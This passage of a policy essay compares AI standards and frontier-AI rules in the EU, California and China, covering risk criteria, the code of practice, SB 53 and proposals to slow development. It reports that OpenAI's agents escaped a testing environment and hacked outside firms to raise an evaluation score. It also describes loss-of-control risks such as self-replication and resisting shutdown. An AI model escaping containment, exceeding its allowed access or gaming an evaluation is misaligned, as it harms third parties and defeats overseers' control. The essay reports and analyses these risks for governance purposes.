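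This is firmer than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, because the draft names the relevant law. The provider still sets its own "quality objectives", the measurable goals that guide its work, but they must help it meet the legal requirements consistently. The draft also describes how a provider could verify that it has controlled risks to rights. It could consult the people affected or groups that represent them, test the system in real conditions, or ask independent experts to review it. These suggestions are in a note, and the advice on consultation is in an informative annex, so a provider can comply without following either.

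Quality management only organises the work. Most of the substance belongs in the standard on risk management, and here CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, is candid. Its scope clause requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The same clause excludes the management of risks faced by organisations, which answers the JRC's main complaint about ISO. The provider must

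- write a policy for setting the criteria, and then the criteria themselves,
- identify hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse,
- estimate how probable and how severe each harm is,
- apply controls in a set order of priority and test them, and
- judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable, one by one and then together.

The word "objective" rules out some evasions, but it doesn't settle much. Take the hiring model that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants under 50 and 30 per cent of those aged 50 or older. A provider could adopt any of these criteria:

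| Criterion for acceptable risk | The model's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The rates of wrongful rejection in the two age groups differ by no more than 25 percentage points | 20 points | Acceptable |
| Qualified older applicants are accepted at least four-fifths as often as younger ones | 70/90, or 78 per cent | Not acceptable |
| The model wrongly rejects no more than 20 per cent of qualified applicants in either group | 30 per cent for the older group | Not acceptable |

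All three criteria are objective in the sense that any two auditors would get the same answer from each row. The provider would still have to defend its choice, and the first row would be embarrassing to defend. The draft has an annex on evidence for the criteria and another on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but both are informative, meaning they set no requirements. A rejected applicant could still sue under age discrimination law, because the presumption of conformity extends only to the AI Act.

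The draft on bias, prEN 18283, also gives the provider some say over which biases it covers. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, its scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. The words "in the context of the AI Act" follow, which should stop a provider from excluding a bias against older people simply by declaring that it doesn't mind it. Still, it is odd to start from what the provider wants when the law exists to protect other people. The draft on datasets makes the bias standard part of its own requirements, so the definition will affect that draft too.

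Could the committee have done better? One common defence of leaving the level open is that rights can't be turned into numbers at all. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) rejects this. On its reading, the Act requires a balancing exercise of the kind courts already perform in rights cases. The risk to a right is set against the purpose of the system, and regulation must bring the balanced risk down to an acceptable level:

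balanced risk ≤ acceptable level

Engineers can help estimate the left-hand side, but the right-hand side is a judgement, like the number of lost hands in the press example. IEC 61508 at least gave manufacturers a common scale. The European drafts have none for unequal treatment, so two providers can both claim an "acceptable" risk and mean quite different things.

The Commission may object to this. It plans to review finished standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and have reproducible tests. If the risk management standard lets a provider choose freely among the three rows above, it seems to fail the first condition.

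### Missed deadlines and the attempt to catch up

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In February that year, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and then a second one in August, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Some of the delay was predictable, since the JRC had reported in 2024 that experts were struggling to agree even on what each new standard should cover.

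Between 14 and 16 October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved a shortcut, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, it would be published without a second vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

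The obvious objection to the shortcut is that the slower consensus process gives people time to fix problems. A consumer group that finds a gap in the protection of rights at the enquiry would normally have a chance to get it fixed before publication. Under the shortcut, the flawed text might take legal effect and the group might have to wait for the next edition. CEN and CENELEC answered that every draft would still go through a public enquiry, that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment, and that the measure was exceptional and temporary. The experts in the small group had also already been doing the work.

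The quality management draft still went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard that month, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

In November 2025, with the law's deadlines approaching, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, the rules would start after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Council and the Parliament enacted the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Parliament's research service dates to 29 May 2026. The rules for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices,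 apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The missing standards were one of the reasons given for the delay.

Slow drafting in a private committee helped postpone legal protection for the people affected. This gives anyone who wants the rules to start later a reason not to hurry, although nothing suggests that anyone in JTC 21 stalled on purpose.

In early December 2026 the main texts stood as follows.

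| Text | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft dated May 2026; German public comment period closed on 11 November |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | German edition of the draft dated November 2026 |
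| prEN 18284 and prEN 18282 | Datasets; cybersecurity | Not yet cited |

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, identifies the legal act behind the October citation as Implementing Decision 2026/2274. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore expect authorities to presume that its quality management meets Article 17 of the Act once that article applies to it. No cited standard yet supports a presumption that any AI system is accurate enough or treats people fairly enough. The German comment period on the risk management standard ends only in November, so that standard looks very unlikely to meet the late 2026 target.

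### Who sits in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, published a report on the AI standards in early 2025. That July it complained to Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. The Observatory argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting and that big technology firms were overrepresented in JTC 21, the drafting committee. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working papers to the public.

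In its reply, the European Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts in the results. This doesn't refute the complaint, because "independents" could include consultants who work for technology companies, and the results count an academic who joins one call a month and an engineer whose employer pays for every meeting equally. The Commission has no official figures of its own. The committee's online platform lists which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. Outsiders who want to check either side's account therefore have to piece the membership together from other sources.

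The Commission added that a central role for industry is reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. A company that has to build a log does know things about logs that a human rights lawyer doesn't, but it also has a stake in how much the log must record.

Still, this committee looks quite different from the one behind ISO 14001, where campaign groups and poorer countries were largely missing. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that writes the standards on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, has experts in every working group, and digital rights and equality organisations also take part. Modest public funding helps. On average, the Commission gives ANEC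 €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for their work on all standards, not only those on AI.

Yet the risk management draft specifies no acceptable level of risk. The absence of campaigners therefore can't fully explain the missing limits, even if companies have more people and more time. It is at least as likely that nobody drafting the standard felt entitled to set a single limit for all high-risk systems, and the Joint Research Centre's advice gave them little reason to try.

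### Free access to the law, but not to the drafting

Standards bodies normally sell their documents, and DIN charges at least €173.40 for its edition of the risk management draft. This is awkward if the finished text has legal effect. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law. On 5 March 2024 it ruled on the Commission's refusal to give copies of harmonised standards to two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards are part of EU law and people should have free access to the law.

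The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of the law and the ruling doesn't cover them. It also says it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anjinho was less certain. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* in April 2026, she noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

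The distinction makes sense in law but is less satisfying in practice. A reader of the finished standard can see that the provider sets its own risk criteria, but would need the minutes to learn whether a consumer group had proposed a limit and who opposed it.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several non-binding suggestions for doing so.

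### Should engineers be settling questions of rights?

Critics have doubted from the start whether standards bodies should do this work. *Standardised bias?* questions both the feasibility and the legitimacy of using standards to protect fundamental rights under the AI Act. A right is meant to protect people even when a majority or a group of experts would rather ignore it, so consensus among national standards bodies is a poor way to decide how much discrimination an older applicant must accept. Judges also tend to settle such questions by examining one case closely, while a standard must cover thousands of systems in advance.

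The Commission answers that it keeps control. It writes the request, seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and it can refuse to cite a standard that falls short. Member states and the European Parliament can object even after citation, which can lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the citation. If the standards prove inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". The Commission showed some willingness to use its judgement when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and when it criticised the drafts in February 2025.

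They are less useful when a standard lacks a threshold. The Commission checks whether a standard covers what the Act requires, but the Act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", so the Commission has no figure to compare the standard with. It also accepts that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Refusing a standard would leave companies with nothing to follow as the new deadlines approached, and the legislature has already postponed the deadlines once for that reason. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

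The critics are therefore right to worry, but the present drafts suggest a different danger from the one they usually describe. The engineers in JTC 21 have mostly left questions of rights for providers to settle. The legislature wrote "acceptable", the committee turned this into a duty to set criteria, and the provider will choose the criteria. A regulator or court may eventually disagree with a provider's choice, but by then the system will have been sorting applicants, and the regulator will have to overcome the presumption of conformity.

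Setting limits for one use at a time would be more promising. A figure that would not suit every high-risk system could suit hiring software, where people have argued about discrimination for decades. The Commission could put such a figure into a common specification or ask for it explicitly in a new request. It would then have to defend the number in public, which may be why it has not offered one.

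All of this concerns high-risk systems. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It instead pointed their developers to a code of practice, which is meant to help them comply but carries no presumption of conformity.

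## Frontier AI safety rules written outside the standards bodies

Governments, rather than ISO or IEC, have written the most specific rules on severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The EU has a code of practice, California has a statute, and China has a safety framework and related national standards. These rules address dangers that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves companies to identify, such as a model that people can no longer shut down. But the EU and California mostly let each company decide how much risk is acceptable. China's standards do set pass marks, mainly for what chatbots may write rather than for whether people can control them.

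### What the EU code asks of developers

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms that stem from what these models can do. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission offers these developers a code of practice in place of a harmonised standard. Independent experts drafted the code, which came out in July 2025, and signing it is voluntary.

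The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code says this may arise from misalignment, where a model's aims or behaviour depart from what people intend, or from deception, self-replication or resistance to having its goals changed.

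A signatory first writes a safety framework. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. Before release, it tests the model, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It then sends a report justifying its decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

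| Clause | Kind | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Write a framework, assess the four risks and report to the AI Office | Process requirement | Nobody; there is no level |
| Test in a way that draws out the model's full abilities, including any it might hide | Test method | The code sets quality criteria, and the company chooses the tests |
| Secure the model against a described group of attackers | Performance requirement | The code, in part |
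| Do not proceed with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable | Prohibition | The company |

The company sets its own limit under the prohibition, even though this looks like the strictest clause. Setting the limit early does help. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company that has already fixed its criteria can't quietly become more tolerant as a release date approaches. The company can still revise its framework, but it must record how and why, and show the AI Office the new version.

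Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 tasks it would have to master to copy itself to an outside server, and sets the tier that requires added safeguards at 50 successes. The model completes 40 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20. If refusals count as failures, it scores 40 and stays below the tier. If they count as successes, on the assumption that the model could have completed those tasks, it scores 60 and the developer has to add safeguards. A competitor that set its tier at 70 could release the same model without them under either method.

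According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), OpenAI had to choose how to count refusals by its GPT-6 Astra model and took the cautious option of counting them as successes. But OpenAI did not have to present this as a judgement about which error is worse. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where such judgements arise and require companies to explain each judgement, without telling them what to decide.

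The code is most specific about theft. Signatories must protect against, among others, outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A company could test its security by hiring such a team to try to break in. The code has no comparable figure for loss of control. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lacked key performance indicators, and its drafters told readers not to expect any in the final text.

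### How the EU has enforced its rules

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the European Commission (2025) published that August. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they comply.

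The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). The incident is close to what the code means by loss of control, so the code already had a test case.

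The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that the Office also questioned the two companies about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It adds that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies, probably because OpenAI's agents were still in testing, while many of the Act's duties depend on a company putting a model on the EU market.

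In November the Commission asked both companies for further details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The AI Office can do more than a private certifier because it can test a model itself, but it has no official figure to cite if it thinks a company's tier is too high.

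### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and does not prohibit such releases.

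SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the framework must also cover a developer's internal use of its models, but that the developer may redact trade secrets and security details.

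SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few causes, including help with weapons and a model evading its developer's control. These figures only determine which risks the developer has to write about. The law sets no limit on how likely such a disaster may be. The developer chooses the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous and what to do when a model reaches them.

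The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as a duty to show alignment with standards, which is too strong, because a developer could probably comply by explaining that it had looked at the existing standards and found none suitable.

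Nearly all of these requirements are procedural. The clearest prohibitions bar developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and from punishing employees who report serious dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold and trivial for the largest developers. Failing to follow its own framework counts as a violation, so a developer has a reason to keep its commitments vague, as with ISO/IEC 42001.

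New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred it because it required reasonable safeguards and told companies not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and removed the ban on release. California and New York thus both gave up a prohibition and kept a duty to publish. Neither state needed China or India to agree, so the need for international consensus can't be the only reason firm limits disappear.

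SB 53 remains law despite President Donald Trump's December 2025 order to curtail state AI laws, because an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Only Congress or a court could override SB 53, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main federal bills on frontier AI would displace stronger state laws. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes California proposals to go further, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

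### China's framework and its pass marks

China published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. The framework warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and its principles now include preventing loss of control. It suggests grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed, and it recommends that people keep the final say. But it is guidance without penalties, and it sets no capability level at which a developer must stop.

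China's national standards are much more exact. GB/T 45654, on the security of generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in February 2024, before either version of the framework. The 2024 document includes these pass marks:

| What the company checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| At least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, reviewed by people | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
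| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions, reviewed by people | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions that the model should answer | Refuses no more than 5 per cent |

These are performance requirements with test methods. The 5 per cent cap on unnecessary refusals stops a company from passing by building a chatbot that refuses everything. The requirements also contain explicit value commitments, in an annex that lists what makes content unacceptable. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and also includes discrimination and infringements of privacy.

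GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary, but for many chatbots, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering them to the Chinese public, so it has good reason to follow the standard. TC260 could write such a list because one government had already decided what people may publish. No international committee would agree on the same list. The pass marks are precise, but they don't measure loss of control. A model could answer all the questions acceptably and still break out of a testing environment.

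### Work meant to feed formal standards

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, might write the missing tests. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it. The department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. In early 2026, CAISI started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

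NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that it opens to public comment and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. The first ones cover AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets, so they are more likely to lead to process requirements and test methods than to limits.

CAISI could soon have a larger role. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making it the government's main evaluator of frontier models and having it measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan lists duties without spelling out the earlier steps they depend on.

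The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill, would give CAISI real authority. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also require companies to "specify" and "adhere to" bounds on how fast their models' capabilities grow, though that wording may still let companies propose the bounds themselves. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

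The closest work by standards bodies in Europe and at ISO covers security and testing. ETSI published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI in 2025, covering threats such as poisoned training data and stolen models. SC 42 has been working on a document about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Neither project defines when a model is too dangerous to release. The EU code lets signatories rely on international standards as far as those standards cover its provisions, but they offer little on loss of control.

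### Proposals to slow the frontier

A week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The 1,324 signatories (a count quoted by Willison, 2026) include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not ask for a slowdown yet or suggest what should trigger one.

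Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was more specific on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but outlines a law based on five principles. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises the details:

- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, not only before release.
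- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers including loss of control, and the government could block a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
- Companies would wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.
- A qualified agency would stop models that reach a given level of capability without matching safeguards.

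The suggested wait is 60 to 90 days. An inspector could enforce this firm limit without deciding whether the model is safe, because a company's records should show when training ended and which models its researchers then used. The last principle would matter more, but Amodei leaves the agency to choose the levels, much as IEC 61508 leaves others to decide how many injuries are tolerable.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment and has delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous point, as Häggström supposes,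 the waits would add 84 days in total. Even the longer version would add only 12 to 18 months.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which companies would raise only after proving their safeguards. They did not say who would enforce the limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, there were still no new laws.

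### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out. Sacks argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a big company with one family of models can absorb, but a business that adapts many small models for its own use can't. Some on the left share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

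Sacks is right that fixed costs burden small firms more, but a legislature can exempt them, as California did with its $500 million threshold. Amodei also aims his proposals at frontier models, not at every business that customises a small one. Exemptions have a drawback, however, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

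Some of Amodei's proposals would hurt Anthropic. A waiting period hurts the company with the best model most, because its competitors can catch up while it waits. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance to protect themselves from lawsuits, and wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. A company seeking protection from competitors and courts would be unlikely to ask for these things. Sacks's criticism is stronger against the power to block training, because a company that already has approved models and good contacts at the agency would find it easier to get its next model approved.

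A small agency in a hurry might copy its capability thresholds from the companies' own frameworks, since the companies have already written thresholds and have most of the test results. The largest developers would then have set the legal limit for everyone, even if the law exempted start-ups.

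## Why value commitments drop out: the cases compared

California dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous AI models even though no foreign government had a vote, so the need for consensus can't fully explain why limits are missing. Other possible causes are trade law, the large share of experts who work for companies, disputes about mandate, the convenience of auditing procedures, the vagueness of rights, and the ease of taking work to another body. Each fits some of the main cases but not others. In the table, a dash means accounts of the drafting name no objectors.

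| Case | What somebody proposed | Result, by kind of clause | Known objectors | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14001 (1996) | No limit on record | Process requirements | – | Certification and buyers' demands |
| ISO 26000 (2010) | A standard on corporate social responsibility | Guidance, with substantive principles | Industry; the United States, Canada, China and India | Nothing |
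| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | No limit on record | Process requirements, with optional controls | – | Certification |
| IEEE 7000 (2021) | A process, from the first draft onwards | Process requirements | – | Nothing, unless a buyer asks for it |
| ITU checklist (2026) | Human rights questions for drafters | No agreement so far | Delegations that the record doesn't name | It would have bound only the ITU's drafters |
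| New IP at the ITU (2019) | A new internet protocol, reportedly with a central shut-off command | Nothing | IETF, RIPE NCC and Western governments | Nothing |
| ICANN and human rights (2016–2019) | A stronger reference to the UN Guiding Principles | A value limited to rights that applicable law already requires | – | ICANN's bylaws |
| ICANN and website content (2024) | Promises by registries to restrict content | Nothing in ICANN's contracts | ICANN's board | Contracts, had the board agreed |
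| IEC 61508 | Failure rates for each safety level | Performance requirements, though others choose the level | – | Inspectors, insurers and courts |
| TLS 1.3 (2018) | Removal of RSA key transport | Prohibition | American banks, network operators and equipment vendors | The protocol has no way to request the old method |
| European draft on AI risk management (2026) | No limit on record | Process requirements | – | EU law, once the Commission cites the text |
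| California (2024–2025) | A ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Mostly process requirements | Governor Newsom | Statute, with fines |

### Removed, or never proposed

In five of these cases, somebody asked for a firmer rule and didn't get it: ISO 26000, the ITU checklist, both ICANN disputes, and California's ban. For ISO 14001, ISO/IEC 42001, IEEE 7000 and the European draft on risk management, no published account shows a committee striking out a limit that a member proposed. This is only weak evidence that nobody proposed one, because the European committee's minutes are closed to the public. People who expect to lose also often don't ask.

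Many limits probably never reach a draft at ISO and IEC because of the order in which committees make decisions. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, explain that committees settle a standard's scope and basic principles early and the details later. To save time, the procedures don't let a committee return to a settled question unless members reject the draft outright. Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers and experts at American and European firms in five industries, from chemicals to medical devices, and received 1,385 responses. Most firms considered early involvement important or very important to influencing a standard.

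A campaign group that first sees a text at the public enquiry is therefore too late to influence the decision that matters most to it. It can suggest a better test method, but the scope may already exclude limits. ISO 26000 fits this account, because ISO's management board gave up on common social commitments before the working group started drafting.

### A quarter of the votes

At ISO and IEC, just over a quarter of the votes can stop a draft. Suppose 40 countries, all P-members, vote on a standard for hiring software, and every vote against comes with a technical reason. The software wrongly rejects some qualified applicants, and the committee has to decide how much the rejection rates for older and younger people may differ.

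| Text | Strict bloc (18 countries) | Middle bloc (11) | Reluctant bloc (11) | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap of at most 5 percentage points | Yes | No | No | 45% | 55% | Fails |
| A gap of at most 15 points | Yes | Yes | No | 72.5% | 27.5% | Fails |
| Each company sets its own limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 0% | Passes |

A limit of 15 points has the support of 29 countries, more than two-thirds, but fails because more than 25 per cent of the votes are against it. If one opposing country changed its mind, the votes against would fall to exactly 25 per cent and the text would pass.

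But the strict bloc's 18 votes are also more than enough to block the text that lets companies choose. The bloc votes yes only because it prefers a weak standard to none, perhaps because its companies want a certificate that customers abroad recognise and its governments can still add a limit by law. The reluctant bloc is content with no standard. So the voting rule favours the side that loses least if the talks fail, which on social and environmental questions is usually the one that doesn't want limits.

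ISO 26000 is the clearest real example. After 23 per cent of votes went against one draft, the drafters changed the text on discrimination to win over the Arab states and China. But China failed to get "respect for difference" placed above international norms.

When a ballot fails, ISO sends the text back to the committee for more work, so the standard can still be approved. ISO/IEC 29500, a format for office documents that Microsoft had developed, failed its ballot in September 2007. After a meeting to deal with the comments, national bodies had 30 days to change their votes, and 14 per cent of the final votes were negative, Quality Digest reported. That dispute was mostly commercial, but the voting rule gives committees a reason to change or drop anything that a large minority dislikes, whether or not it concerns values.

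Blocking can't explain IEEE 7000, because it never contained a list of values to remove. It also doesn't explain the California case or the European draft, on which China and the United States have no vote.

### Fear of trade law

Trade negotiators have good reason to be suspicious of technical rules. Büthe and Mattli recount that in 1986 a Japanese safety association adopted a ski standard that no foreign manufacturer met, arguing that Japanese snow was "different". The TBT Agreement discourages such standards by favouring national rules that follow an international standard.

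This gives governments a reason to keep numbers out of the international text. A country with lax rules may face lawful bans on its goods from customers abroad if the number is strict, while a lax number may force a country with strict rules to justify them. A requirement to assess the risk gives opponents of either country little to cite.

The evidence for this explanation is unusually direct, because government experts openly raised concerns of this kind in the talks on ISO 26000. They may have overestimated the risk. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), two WTO staff members, point out in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* that governments keep some flexibility over which standard they choose and how they use it. But a draft can lose votes because of such concerns even if no trade panel would ever confirm them.

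IEC 61508 counts against the trade-law explanation. It is an international standard like any other under the TBT Agreement, yet it contains a table of failure rates. Trade law also has little to do with ICANN's bylaws or the wording of a Californian statute. Trade law may have influenced ISO/IEC 42001, but no published account shows a delegation raising it there.

### Who supplies the experts

ISO estimated that about 50,000 people took part in its technical work at the end of 2009, and IEC about 10,000. Büthe and Mattli write that most came from industry, that their firms paid the costs, and that non-commercial interests tend to have too few representatives.

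Campaign groups can apply to join a committee as liaison organisations, but two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve. ISO/IEC tell committees to treat these organisations' comments like those of national bodies, but not to assume that a liaison organisation's refusal to back a text is sustained opposition. A committee can therefore declare consensus even if a consumer group withholds its support.

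Companies that sell in many countries want one standard for every market. A standard without thresholds suits them because it needs no national variants and gives injured customers fewer ways to prove a breach. This explanation fits ISO 14001, whose industrial supporters hoped for lighter regulation, and the decision to drop the word "corporate" from the project that became ISO 26000.

This explanation fits ISO 26000 and the European AI committee less well, because campaigners took part in both and still obtained no binding limit.

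Companies also disagree with one another. American banks lost the argument over TLS 1.3. ICANN's contracts protect trademark owners, which are also companies. A maker of light curtains gains from the IEC's scale, because customers can compare two products that both claim SIL 2. In the survey, 93 per cent of European firms but only 52 per cent of American ones thought standards should come "first and foremost" from the international level. Büthe and Mattli attribute this difference to domestic institutions. A European country usually has one national body, which passes on information early and speaks for everyone, while hundreds of American organisations compete.

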